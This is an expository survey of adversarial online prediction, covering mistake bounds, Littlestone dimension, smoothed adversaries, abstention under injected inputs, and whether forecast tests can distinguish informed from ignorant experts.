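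The powers of 3 keep the limit away from every earlier input. With midpoints, every finite record has a cut-off that fits it, but an infinite record may not. If it rains after a humidity of 1/2 and stays dry after 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, the cut-off would have to be below 1/2 but no lower than any of these numbers, which is impossible because they get arbitrarily close to 1/2.

If the forecaster is deterministic, her method determines the whole sequence and the cut-off c before the first round. The fixed rule with cut-off c therefore beats her however many rounds are played. She could match that rule if she knew c, but using c would change her method, and a rule with a different cut-off would then beat her.

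No continuous rule performs this well. For example, a rule that rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 over an interval of width one millionth centred on c is right for at least the first 12 rounds. But the inputs soon fall inside the interval and approach its centre, where the rule forecasts 0 and its loss is 1 per round, no better than the forecaster's.

Under a fixed law, the difference between the jump and the steep slope hardly matters. If the humidity is uniform between 0 and 1, it falls on the slope about once in a million evenings. As Vovk pointed out, continuity and boundedness hold almost automatically under a fixed law, because of Luzin's and Ulam's theorems. Luzin's theorem applies to every measurable rule, and practically any rule one could write down is measurable. Both theorems allow exceptions on a set of inputs that depends on the law and has very small total probability under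 it, but an adversary can present exceptional inputs every evening.

Vovk defends the restriction to continuous rules by arguing that a forecaster should compete only with computable rules, and that computable functions are continuous, a view that goes back to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. For example, no finite number of digits can establish that a humidity exactly equals the cut-off. However, Vovk (2017), in *Competing with stationary prediction strategies*, acknowledges that some influential modern definitions of computability don't require continuity.

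### Counting mistakes with a tree

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives the exact number of mistakes an adversary can force when some rule in the class fits all the data. It proves the result for finite classes, and *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) states it for infinite ones too.

A mistake tree has an input at each branching point, with one branch for rain and one for dry. A tree of depth d is complete if every path has d branching points and some rule in the class fits all the outcomes along it. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of its deepest complete tree, or infinity if there are complete trees of every depth. For cut-offs, placing 1/2 at the first branching point, 1/4 and 3/4 at the next two, and so on gives complete trees of every depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

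An adversary can force d mistakes using a tree of inputs. It presents the input at the top, picks an outcome that contradicts the forecast, and follows the branch for that outcome to the next input. After d rounds, a single rule still fits all the outcomes.

To make no more than d mistakes, the forecaster keeps a list of the rules that fit the data so far. Each new input divides the list into rules that say rain and rules that say dry. She gives the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. Littlestone calls this the standard optimal algorithm, and its proof is short:

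1. Suppose her list has dimension k. If both groups also had dimension k, one could join their trees under the new input to make a complete tree of depth k + 1, which is impossible.
2. At least one group therefore has dimension k − 1 or less. If she errs, the rules that remain are the group with the smaller dimension, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1.
3. The dimension starts at d and never rises. It can't fall below 0, because the true rule stays on the list. She therefore makes at most d mistakes.

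A simpler method, halving, follows the majority of the rules still on the list. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the number of mistakes is at most log₂ of the number of rules. Halving isn't always optimal. Littlestone gives a class of nine rules on which it can make three mistakes, while the standard optimal algorithm never makes more than two.

If the tree has the same input at every branching point of a given level, its inputs form a set on which the rules produce every pattern. The VC dimension is therefore never larger than the Littlestone dimension, but it can be far smaller:

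| Class of rules | Possible inputs | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain above a cut-off | 1,000 levels | 1 | 9 |
| Rain inside an interval | 1,000 levels | 2 | 18 |
| Rain at no more than 5 levels | 1,000 levels | 5 | 5 |
| Every possible rule | 1,000 levels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rain above a cut-off | all numbers from 0 to 1 | 1 | infinite |

The figure for intervals comes from a formula in Daga and Ramu's *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026). They also show that the natural method, which waits for a wet day and then searches for both ends of the interval, can make one more mistake than necessary on about half the grid sizes below 100,000.

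Randomising can at best halve a forecaster's expected number of mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues prove this by drawing the inputs and labels from a random path of the tree, on which any forecaster is wrong half the time on average. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) shows that the lowest expected number of mistakes a forecaster can guarantee is exactly a randomised version of the same dimension.

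According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), people usually read Littlestone's theorem as a negative result, because even some simple classes have infinite dimension. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) even describes classes of finite dimension as "somewhat contrived", which seems too harsh when the inputs are yes-or-no facts. Suppose a weather station checks 1,000 warning signs, and it rains exactly when at least one of three particular signs is present. In Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, each sign starts with weight 1, and the forecaster predicts rain if the weights of the signs present total more than 500. When she misses rain, she doubles the weights of the signs that were present. When she wrongly predicts rain, she sets the weights of the signs that were present to zero. She makes at most 61 mistakes, whichever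 signs an adversary presents, and no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 24.

### When no rule in the class fits

Real rain will not follow any cut-off exactly, so the forecaster needs a regret bound. She must also randomise her forecasts, and each outcome must be fixed before she makes her random draw. If the outcome could depend on the draw, she could not guarantee low regret even against a class of two rules, as Thomas Cover observed in 1965.

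Ben-David and colleagues reduce the problem to combining experts. Take any rule in a class of Littlestone dimension d, and run the standard optimal algorithm on the outcomes that the rule would produce. The algorithm errs in at most d rounds. For each possible set of at most d rounds, they create an expert who runs the algorithm but reverses its answer in those rounds. One of these experts then copies the rule exactly, whatever inputs arrive. There are about T^d experts or fewer, so exponential weights keep the expected regret to at most

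√((d/2) T ln T).

The lower bound on regret is √(dT/8). In the proof, the forecaster sees each of the d inputs on a path through the tree T/d times in a row, and a fair coin decides every outcome. She can't do better than guessing, while the best rule in hindsight matches the majority outcome for each input.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) removed the ln T factor from the upper bound in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, so the optimal regret is of order √(dT). For a finite class, the number of rules gives another upper bound on regret. With cut-offs on 1,000 levels and 10,000 rounds, the best guaranteed regret is between about 106 and 186.

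### Samples that misrepresent the data

A law of large numbers can fail for the same reason. Suppose a statistician who can't store every reading keeps each one with probability 1/10. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) let an adversary choose each reading after learning which earlier ones she kept. The adversary presents the midpoint of an interval, then repeats this in the upper half if she keeps the reading and in the lower half if she doesn't. Each new reading is higher than everything in her sample and lower than everything she has discarded. After 10,000 readings, her sample consists of the lowest 1,000 or so, and its median is near the 5th percentile of the data.

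Her sample is still accurate for any one cut-off fixed in advance. The adversary can't influence the coin that decides whether she keeps a reading, so the sampling error for that cut-off is a martingale. The attack works because one of the infinitely many cut-offs separates the kept readings from the discarded ones.

With a finite number M of cut-offs, the probability of a large error at any of them is at most the sum of the small probabilities for each. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a sample of 2(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε² readings is accurate to within ε for all M cut-offs with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method keeps a sample of fixed size and replaces old readings at random. For a million cut-offs and ε = δ = 0.05, about 14,000 readings are enough, no matter how long the data run.

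Alon and colleagues show that a sample of fixed size can be accurate for a whole class of sets and streams of any length if and only if the class's Littlestone dimension d is finite. A sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is then enough. For independent readings, the same statement holds with the VC dimension in place of the Littlestone dimension. They derive both the sampling and regret bounds from the sequential Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in a class can match a series of coin tosses when each input may depend on the earlier tosses. Cut-offs on the whole interval can match any finite series perfectly.

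### How much precision the adversary needs

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev say that one might call their attack "theoretical only". To force 1,000 mistakes with midpoints, Reality needs about 2^1,000 possible humidities, which means readings with about 300 decimal digits, and no hygrometer is that precise.

This objection is right for cut-offs on a single reading. A grid of k levels allows k + 1 different cut-off rules, so halving makes at most log₂(k + 1) mistakes, which means at most 9 for 1,000 levels and 19 for a million. Each extra decimal digit adds three or four to this limit. With 1,000 levels, an adversary can force only slightly more mistakes than the limit of 7.5 expected mistakes for 1,000 independent readings.

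Limited precision helps much less with richer classes. Vovk (2018), in *Competing with Markov prediction strategies*, proves that a forecaster can compete with every rule, however discontinuous, that sees only the first m binary digits of the input. Her average loss is eventually at most 2^(−m) above the rule's, but the time this takes depends on the rule. If the rule can be any function of 20 binary digits, an adversary can force a mistake at each of the roughly one million possible inputs. Ten readings with a hundred levels each allow 10^20 inputs, so in practice a forecaster competing with every rule on them would never finish learning. She would do far better with a structured class, such as rules that predict rain when every reading lies in its own interval. Daga and Ramu cite a proof that the optimal number of mistakes for such a class grows only like the number of readings times the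 logarithm of the number of levels.

### Inputs without bound and the whole past as input

The precision objection also assumes that the set of possible inputs stays fixed. If the input is the number of days since the station opened, it is always a whole number, so precision does not matter. Reality makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent. A rule whose graph has a tent of height 1 over the number of each wet day, narrow enough not to reach the neighbouring days, and equals 0 elsewhere is continuous and fits every outcome. Vovk uses this construction to show why his theorem on continuous rules needs bounded inputs.

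Replacing n by 1/n would keep the inputs bounded, but the tents would crowd together near zero. If wet and dry days kept alternating, no rule continuous at zero could fit them all. The boundedness condition thus limits the rules as well as the data, because a rule's forecasts must approach a limit as n grows. Vovk's paper on stationary strategies makes this explicit by allowing unbounded inputs if the rules extend continuously to points added at infinity. A forecaster who expects seasons could instead use the day of the year, which repeats.

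The second problem arises when the input is the complete record of past outcomes. Each day's record is longer than the one before, so no input ever repeats. For any sequence of outcomes, some rule assigns to each record the outcome that followed it, so Reality can again contradict every forecast. Because each outcome is a single bit, the number of possible records doubles every day. If the rules may use only the last ten outcomes, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the halving algorithm makes at most 1,024 mistakes.

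To allow strategies that use the full past, Vovk treats two histories as close if they agree over a long recent stretch. He constructs a forecaster that competes with every strategy that is continuous in this sense and stationary, meaning that it doesn't use the date explicitly. Inputs, outcomes and predictions must each stay within a compact set. Continuity then makes a strategy's forecasts depend almost entirely on some fixed number of recent rounds. Without stationarity, a strategy could assign an outcome to each date, as in the day-number example. The weather itself need not be stationary, and stationary strategies can still follow trends. Vovk's own forecaster is not stationary, because it needs to know how long the game has lasted to weight the strategies by their losses since the start.

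## Restrictions on the adversary that restore prediction

The midpoint strategy works only when Reality can place each reading exactly, the forecaster doesn't know which readings are coming, and she must always answer. If any of these conditions fails, Reality can no longer keep her from learning a cut-off. For richer classes, the guarantees then depend mainly on the VC dimension instead of the Littlestone dimension, although Reality keeps much of its freedom.

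### Inputs that Reality can't place exactly

Suppose Reality chooses the humidity, but the hygrometer adds a random error of up to half a percentage point in either direction. Reality can then choose an interval of width 0.01 that will contain the reading, but can't control where in that interval the reading falls. Rakhlin and colleagues introduced such "smoothed" adversaries into online learning in 2011. The idea came from Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng, who had used small random errors to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method, is fast in practice but very slow on specially built examples.

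In the modern definition, Reality picks a probability distribution for the next input based on everything that has happened so far, and the input is drawn at random from it. The density of this distribution can't exceed 1/σ times the density of a fixed base measure at any point, so a region with probability q under the base measure has probability at most q/σ in any round. If σ is 1, the inputs are independent draws from the base measure. As σ approaches 0, Reality's choice becomes almost unrestricted. In the hygrometer example, the base measure is uniform between 0 and 1, and σ is 0.01.

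The midpoint strategy now fails even if some cut-off fits all the outcomes. Under this strategy, the forecaster predicts rain if the reading is above the middle of the interval that can still contain the cut-off.

1. Each mistake at least halves this interval, so after K mistakes its length is at most 2^(−K).
2. She can err only when a reading lands inside the interval. After K mistakes, this has probability at most 2^(−K)/σ in each round.
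3. Over T rounds, she therefore expects at most K + T/(2^K σ) mistakes, for any K.

With 10,000 rounds and K = 19, this is about 21. If Reality could place the readings exactly, it could force 10,000.

Rain may depend on the true humidity rather than the reading. Reality can still run the midpoint strategy on the true humidity, but the error in the readings will soon make the outcomes look random to anyone who sees only the readings. No cut-off on the readings will predict well, so the forecaster's regret can be low even though her forecasts are poor.

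Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend the result to every class of finite VC dimension. The usual proofs need independent inputs, but Reality can make each input depend on all the earlier ones. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) had already shown how an adaptive adversary breaks those proofs. The 2021 paper solves the problem with a coupling, which generates Reality's inputs together with a larger sample of independent inputs that contains them.

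Suppose Reality picks a region S that has probability σ under the base measure, and the input is a random point of S. One can generate this input as follows:

1. Draw k independent points from the base measure, without looking at S.
2. If any of them land in S, choose one of those at random as the input.
3. If none do, draw the input from S separately.

The input has the right distribution because a point that lands in S is uniformly distributed on S. The k points are independent of everything that came before, however Reality chose S. Step 3 is needed with probability (1 − σ)^k. The construction also covers every other distribution that the definition permits, because each is a mixture of uniform distributions on regions at least as large as S.

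With σ = 0.01, 10,000 rounds and 1,833 points a round, the chance of ever needing step 3 is below 1 in 10,000. So a sample of 18.33 million independent points almost certainly contains all of Reality's inputs. The inputs can then crowd into a small region only if sampled points do too, and independent points rarely do. The closest two of 18.33 million uniform points are typically about 3 × 10^(−15) apart, while the midpoint strategy places inputs closer together than that after 48 halvings.

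The forecaster can therefore replace the infinite class of cut-offs with a finite list. If she combines 10 million evenly spaced cut-offs by exponential weights, her regret against the best of them is at most 284 over 10,000 rounds, even if no cut-off fits the outcomes. Any other cut-off differs from its neighbour on the list only for readings that fall between the two. Very probably, no such gap contains more than 16 of the 18.33 million points, so her total expected regret is at most about 300. If σ is a hundred times smaller, a list of a billion cut-offs keeps her total expected regret to about 340.

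For a class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√(dT ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. They also show that for some classes, no method can do better than order √(dT ln(1/(dσ))).

### Computation and the base measure

A list of 10 million cut-offs is manageable, but the length of the list can grow exponentially with the VC dimension d. The standard bound on its length for accuracy ε is (41/ε)^d rules, which is about 10^43 for d = 5 and ε = 10^(−7). Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, avoid the list by assuming a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule for any data set. One of their methods calls it only twice a round, but its regret is 1/√σ times that for independent inputs, or ten times as large for σ = 0.01. They also prove that any method that commits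 to a rule in the class before seeing each input needs computing time of order at least 1/√σ. The number of rounds needed to learn grows only with ln(1/σ), so when σ is tiny, computing time is the main limit.

The forecaster also needs to know the base measure to choose her list. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, gives an algorithm that needs neither the base measure nor σ. Its regret is of order √(dT/σ), multiplied by a power of ln T. The dependence on σ is much worse than before, and this is unavoidable. For some class of VC dimension d, every method can expect at least

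min(√(dT(1 − σ)/σ)/12, T/24)

mistakes against some smoothed adversary, even if a rule in the class fits perfectly.

Knowing the base measure makes a large difference when there are many readings. Suppose there are ten, and Reality can confine each to a tenth of its range, so that σ is 10^(−10). If the base measure is known, this adds only ln(10^10), or about 23, to the logarithm in the regret bound. If it is unknown and d = 1, the lower bound stays at one mistake in 24 rounds for the first 40 billion rounds.

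*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives a computationally efficient method that works when the base measure is unknown, with regret that exceeds the optimal rate only by a factor of √d. Blanchard's result for numerical outcomes covers only comparisons with a rule fixed in advance. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) addresses the harder comparison with the best rule in hindsight. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) studies probability forecasts under log-loss.

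### Inputs on a list known in advance

In a game from *Online Learning Versus Offline Learning* (Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1997), the adversary writes down the whole sequence of inputs and shows it to the forecaster before the first round. It still chooses each outcome after hearing her forecast, but some rule in the class must fit all the outcomes. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) illustrates the game with an airport that knows its flight schedule months ahead but not which days will be busy.

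Suppose the list contains 1,023 different humidities. Cut-off rules can produce only 1,024 patterns of outcomes on them, so the halving algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes. The adversary can force all 10 by listing 1/2 first, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths, and so on. For each of the ten denominators, exactly one humidity falls inside the interval that can still contain the cut-off, and the adversary contradicts her forecast there. With the midpoint strategy, it could force a mistake in all 1,023 rounds.

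Hanneke and colleagues prove that for n rounds, the number of mistakes an adversary can force always grows in one of three ways:

- It equals n if the VC dimension is infinite.
- It grows like ln n if the VC dimension is finite and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.
- It stays below a constant if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

The logarithm comes from counting patterns. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n inputs, where e is about 2.718, so the halving algorithm makes at most d log₂(en/d) mistakes. If no rule in the class fits all the outcomes, the forecaster can treat each pattern as an expert. For cut-offs and 10,000 listed humidities, her expected regret is at most 215, provided the adversary fixes each outcome before her random draw.

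Making the adversary fix the inputs in advance helps the forecaster only if the forecaster also sees them in advance. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, point out that an adversary that fixes the inputs early but reveals them one at a time can force a deterministic forecaster to make as many mistakes as an unrestricted adversary could, because it can simulate the forecaster's moves.

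Halving uses only the set of inputs on the list, so its bound holds even if the adversary chooses their order as it goes along. *Efficient Transductive Online Learning via Randomized Rounding* (2011) studies this version of the problem and shows that an efficient algorithm for fitting rules to past data yields an efficient online forecaster. A hygrometer with 1,000 levels also limits the inputs to a known set, which is why limited precision helped against the midpoint strategy.

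For a class with finite Littlestone dimension d, it was unclear for nearly thirty years how much the list could help. In the best known example, the list reduced the number of mistakes by a third, while the known lower bounds allowed a reduction from d to about ln d. Chase and colleagues settled the question by proving that an adversary can always force at least order √d mistakes, and that for some classes it can't force more than that.

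In the proof of the lower bound, the adversary must force mistakes without eliminating possible rules too quickly. It starts with 2^d rules that could be true. If nearly all the remaining rules predict rain and the adversary chooses a dry day to contradict the forecaster, it eliminates nearly all of them and can force few further mistakes. It therefore contradicts her only when at least a fraction of about 2^(−√d) of the remaining rules predict the less popular outcome. Each forced mistake then halves the number of remaining rules at most about √d times, and the other rounds account for few halvings. The list of rules is constructed so that only one remains at the end, which takes d halvings in all, so there must be about √d mistakes.

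Few weather forecasters could use these results with their usual data. The inputs can include the date, the tides and the position of the sun, but not yesterday's rain or any reading that responds to the forecasts.

### Permission to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner decline to answer on some inputs. The learner trains a rule on n labelled inputs drawn independently from a probability law P. An adversary who knows P, the training data and the trained rule then picks any n test inputs. The learner sees all of them before deciding which to answer. The paper assumes that some rule in the learner's class labels every training and test input correctly.

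Errors on the test inputs are counted separately from rejections of inputs drawn from P. No method could keep all rejections rare, because an adversary can choose test inputs that are all unlike anything in the training data. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 has no cases of COVID-19 in its training data.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a rule h. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and rejects every input on which the two differ. It repeats this until it finds no such rule. The error and rejection rates are both of order √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in general. With d = 5 and 50,000 training inputs, √(d/n) is about 1 per cent, compared with a rate of 0.01 per cent when the test inputs also come from P. The learner has to see the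 test inputs as a batch, since otherwise an adversary who found a single error could repeat it indefinitely.

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, each input is either a fresh draw from a fixed law or one the adversary chooses freely. The adversary can inject as many inputs as it likes, but must decide whether to inject before it sees the draw. All outcomes must follow one rule in the class. The forecaster may abstain instead of predicting, and she never learns which inputs were genuine draws. Her mistakes count in every round, but her abstentions count only when the input is genuine.

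For cut-offs, the learner can avoid all errors by abstaining whenever the reading lies in the interval that can still contain the cut-off. Injected readings can only shrink that interval, so the nth genuine reading lands in it with probability at most 2/n, the same bound as when all readings are independent. Over 10,000 rounds, she expects fewer than 20 abstentions on genuine readings. If the adversary injects midpoints of the interval, she abstains and is not penalized.

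This caution can fail badly for richer classes. Suppose it rains only when the humidity is in some narrow interval that the forecaster doesn't know, and genuine readings never fall there. Any new reading might be in the interval, so she would abstain every time. To avoid this, she has to predict when a mistake would teach her a lot.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show how to do this when she knows the law of the genuine inputs. Let ρ_k be the probability that the rules still consistent with the data can produce every pattern of outcomes on k fresh draws. Her remaining uncertainty is the sum of β^k ρ_k for k from 0 to d, where β is a number she chooses. In each round:

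1. She calculates what her uncertainty would be after rain and after a dry day.
2. If it would stay large either way, she abstains.
3. Otherwise she predicts the outcome that would leave more uncertainty. If she is wrong, her uncertainty falls to at most three-quarters of its previous value.

The learner's uncertainty starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1, so she makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of unneeded abstentions is at most 2T/β. For d = 10 and β = T = 10,000, she makes at most 320 mistakes and, in expectation, at most two unneeded abstentions. The 2023 paper's bound on mistakes grows as d² rather than d.

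A forecaster who does not know the law can make far more mistakes and unneeded abstentions. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves this with a class of VC dimension 1. Suppose a million rounds are split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block has its own 1,000 types of evening, which appear at random, and only one of these types brings rain. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are genuine, and the adversary injects all the others. An abstention is unneeded if the input is genuine, which has probability 1/1,000. A prediction is wrong with probability at least about 1/2,700, because the forecaster may not have seen the block's rainy type yet. She therefore expects at least about 370 mistakes and unneeded abstentions, compared with a bound of 50 for VC dimension 1 when the law is known.

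Blanchard and colleagues show that when the adversary fixes its injections in advance, a forecaster who doesn't know the law can keep her mistakes to order T^α and her expected unneeded abstentions to order dT^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. No method does better on every class. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) had earlier bounded both by order T^(3/4), apart from factors that depend on d and ln T. If the adversary adapts, similar bounds hold for linear rules and some other structured classes.

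The proof for injections fixed in advance needs very little randomness. The adversary can even choose the genuine inputs, as long as they arrive in random order.

Whether abstaining on injected inputs should go unpenalized depends on the application. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take. If it abstains, it waits for the answer, as it would have without guessing. But a weather forecaster who abstains before an unprecedented storm leaves her users without a forecast when they most need one.

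### Which sources of inputs allow learning at all

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017), Hanneke dropped the benchmark class and asked which random processes of inputs let a forecaster learn every rule, so that her long-run share of mistakes tends to zero. This is impossible if the inputs can be divided into countably many cells such that the share of rounds in which the process enters a new cell doesn't tend to zero. A rule that labels each cell by a coin toss then forces the forecaster to guess on every first visit. The midpoint strategy prevents learning in this way because it produces a new point every round. Independent draws avoid the problem because the cells they haven't yet visited soon have little total probability.

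*Universal Online Learning* (2022) completes the characterisation for bounded losses and gives a single method that works for every process under which learning is possible. The method copies the outcome of the nearest past input, but deletes a past input once it has been the nearest neighbour a fixed number of times. These guarantees don't bound how long learning takes. They also assume that learning is possible under the process at hand, which a forecaster can't confirm from a finite record. Hanneke calls this the "optimist's assumption", and *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) explains the term.

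### What each restriction asks one to believe

The table compares the restrictions for 10,000 rounds in which some cut-off fits every outcome.

| Restriction | What one must believe about the inputs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed inputs, σ = 0.01 | No region ever has more than 100 times its base probability | about 21 expected mistakes |
| Known list | Every input will come from the list | 13 mistakes |
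| Abstention | Apart from injected inputs, they come from one law or in random order | no mistakes, fewer than 20 expected unneeded abstentions |

The forecaster can have only the list before she starts. Smoothness assigns probabilities to the inputs, which Vovk wanted to avoid, but it only limits how high those probabilities can be. Skeptic could test those limits by betting on a small region at odds set by its highest permitted probability. He would get rich if readings fell there much more often than that probability allows.

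Smoothness is plausible for physical measurements, which always contain some error, but less so for inputs that record the past. If the input includes yesterday's rain, that entry is known exactly. With a fair coin as the base measure for each past outcome, including the last ten outcomes divides σ by 1,024. When the base measure is known, this adds only 6.9 to the logarithm in the regret bound. But if the input includes the entire record, σ halves every day and the guarantee becomes useless.

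The abstention results also require one rule to fit every outcome, including those on injected inputs. In rain forecasting, this is an assumption about how rain depends on the readings, and it is implausible for any rule that uses only a few of them. The results for smoothed inputs and known lists of inputs don't need this assumption, since they bound regret for arbitrary outcomes.

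## What these guarantees show about a forecaster's knowledge

A forecaster who uses K29 doesn't need to know anything about the weather, yet her weighted errors stay small on every sequence. A forecaster who randomises can also be calibrated whatever happens. If anyone who carefully tracks past forecasts and outcomes can achieve such a record, it is doubtful that the record shows the forecaster knows anything.

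### The sceptical argument

The doubt can be set out in four premises:

1. For a given test, some strategy passes with high probability on every sequence of outcomes.
2. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can run that strategy.
3. An ignorant forecaster who runs it is therefore about as likely to pass as one who knows the true probabilities.
4. Passing is evidence of knowledge only if it is more likely for someone who has the knowledge than for someone who lacks it.

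If all four premises hold, passing the test is no evidence of knowledge. The last premise is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose half of all forecasters are informed and pass 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are ignorant, use the strategy and pass 94 per cent of the time. A pass then leaves the chance that a forecaster is informed at about 50 per cent. But if only one ignorant forecaster in ten knows the strategy, and the others guess and pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance to about 84 per cent. So the argument matters mainly where forecasters have a reason to optimise for the test.

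The first premise is obviously true of weak tests, such as one that compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) proved that it is also true of any stricter test that doesn't reject forecasters who announce the true conditional probabilities. Someone who doesn't know these probabilities can still produce forecasts that the test won't reject, whatever the sequence.

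### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, spell out the conditions. A tester, Alice, chooses a test, and an expert, Bob, chooses his forecasts after seeing it. They assume that:

- **The test accepts the truth.** Whatever process generates the outcomes, an expert who announces its probabilities fails with probability at most ε.
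- **The test is future-independent.** A rejection on day n depends only on the outcomes so far and on forecasts up to that day, not on what Bob would forecast later.
- **Bob knows the test,** or guesses it correctly.

For any δ above zero, Bob can then choose his forecasts at random in a way that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence. If the test rejects the truth 5 per cent of the time, he can pass 94.9 per cent of the time.

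The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature. If Bob knew the probabilities with which Nature picked the outcomes, he could announce them and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test is designed to pass true forecasts with at least that probability. A minimax theorem implies that he can do almost as well without knowing Nature's strategy, by choosing his forecasts at random from a suitable distribution. The proof shows that this distribution exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute it.

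Penalties don't keep ignorant experts away either. Suppose Alice pays Bob 1,000 for his forecasts and fines him 20,000 if her test rejects them. If Bob is informed, he expects to pay at most 1,000 in fines, so he accepts. If he is ignorant and judges the offer by the worst possible sequence, he expects to pay at most slightly more than 1,000, so he also accepts if Alice raises the fee slightly. A larger fine would deter him whether or not he is informed.

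A test can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: accepting the truth, future-independence, and resistance to ignorant experts. For example, a test that rejects everybody is future-independent and resists ignorant experts. Under the prequential principle, this limit is hard to avoid, because a test is future-independent if it rejects forecasts at some finite time using only the announced forecasts and outcomes.

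Alice may also know something about the process. The theorem still holds if she knows that the daily probability of rain is always between, for example, 20 and 70 per cent. It can fail if she knows that the probability is never between 40 and 60 per cent. Nature could then choose either 30 or 70 per cent with equal chance, which makes the overall probability of rain 50 per cent. The minimax argument fails because her test need not accept a forecast of 50 per cent.

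Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, drops the requirement that rejection happen at a finite time. His theorem covers every Borel test, which includes practically any test one could write down, even one whose result depends on the whole infinite record. It also covers forecasts any finite number of days ahead.

### Keeping the test secret

Bob can't prepare for every test at once. Olszewski and Sandroni prove this, and a 20-day example shows why. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible records for 20 days, so at least one has a probability of no more than about one in a million, averaged over the forecasts Bob might choose. Alice writes that record in a sealed envelope. She will reject Bob if the record comes true and his forecasts gave it a combined probability of 5 per cent or less. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities passes this test with probability at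 least 95 per cent. But if the record comes true, Bob passes with probability at most 20 in a million.

Vovk's demand that forecasters agree in advance on how others may test them does not give Bob everything he needs, because the players in the betting game agree only on the rules. Defensive forecasting also needs Skeptic to disclose his bets before the forecaster makes a forecast, so a Skeptic who keeps them secret can still expose an ignorant forecaster.

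But he will do so only if he picks a good strategy. Alice can catch Bob with her envelope only if her record comes true. She would need luck or knowledge of the weather to choose the right record, so she has in effect become a second forecaster.

### Asking for a complete theory

We could instead require Bob to submit a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every day after every possible history. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg (2006) and Olszewski and Sandroni, in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), found tests of such theories that accept the true theory and that no ignorant expert can pass by choosing a theory at random. These tests can reject a theory partly because of its predictions for circumstances that haven't arisen.

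A test that requires a forecast for every possible history is impractical for most real forecasters, because the number of histories doubles every day. With inputs, a theory must also give a forecast for every input that might arrive. If the theory must assign probabilities to the inputs too, it becomes the joint distribution that Vovk wanted to avoid.

Shmaya gives an example that needs only one number a day. Each evening the expert states the probability that there will be infinitely many wet days. He passes if his forecasts converge to 1 when there are infinitely many and to 0 when there are not. An expert who knows the law passes with probability one, by a standard theorem about martingales. If an expert doesn't know the law and doesn't randomise, some sequence of weather makes him fail. In this sequence, the weather stays dry until his forecast is 50 per cent or less, then there is one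 wet day, and the pattern repeats. If his forecast keeps falling to 50 per cent or less, there are infinitely many wet days and his forecasts don't converge to 1. If it eventually stays above 50 per cent, the weather stays dry for good and his forecasts don't converge to 0. Shmaya proves that even if the expert randomises, some sequence makes him fail with probability at least one half. However, Alice can't tell after any finite number of days whether an expert has passed.

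### Comparing two forecasters

*On comparison of expert* (2017) points out that people often face conflicting experts in medicine, finance and weather forecasting, yet work on testing experts has almost entirely ignored comparisons. One exception is *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), which shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The test requires no prior knowledge of those probabilities and no forecasts for circumstances that didn't arise, and it reaches any desired precision in a fixed finite time.

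The test compares likelihoods. Let P be the product of the probabilities that the informed expert gave to the actual outcomes, and Q the same product for her ignorant rival. A short argument shows why Q soon falls behind:

1. In a round where she says p and he says q, the ratio of his probability for the outcome to hers has a square root whose expected value is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)).
2. This is never more than 1 − (p − q)²/2. If the forecasts differ by 10 points or more, it is at most 0.995.
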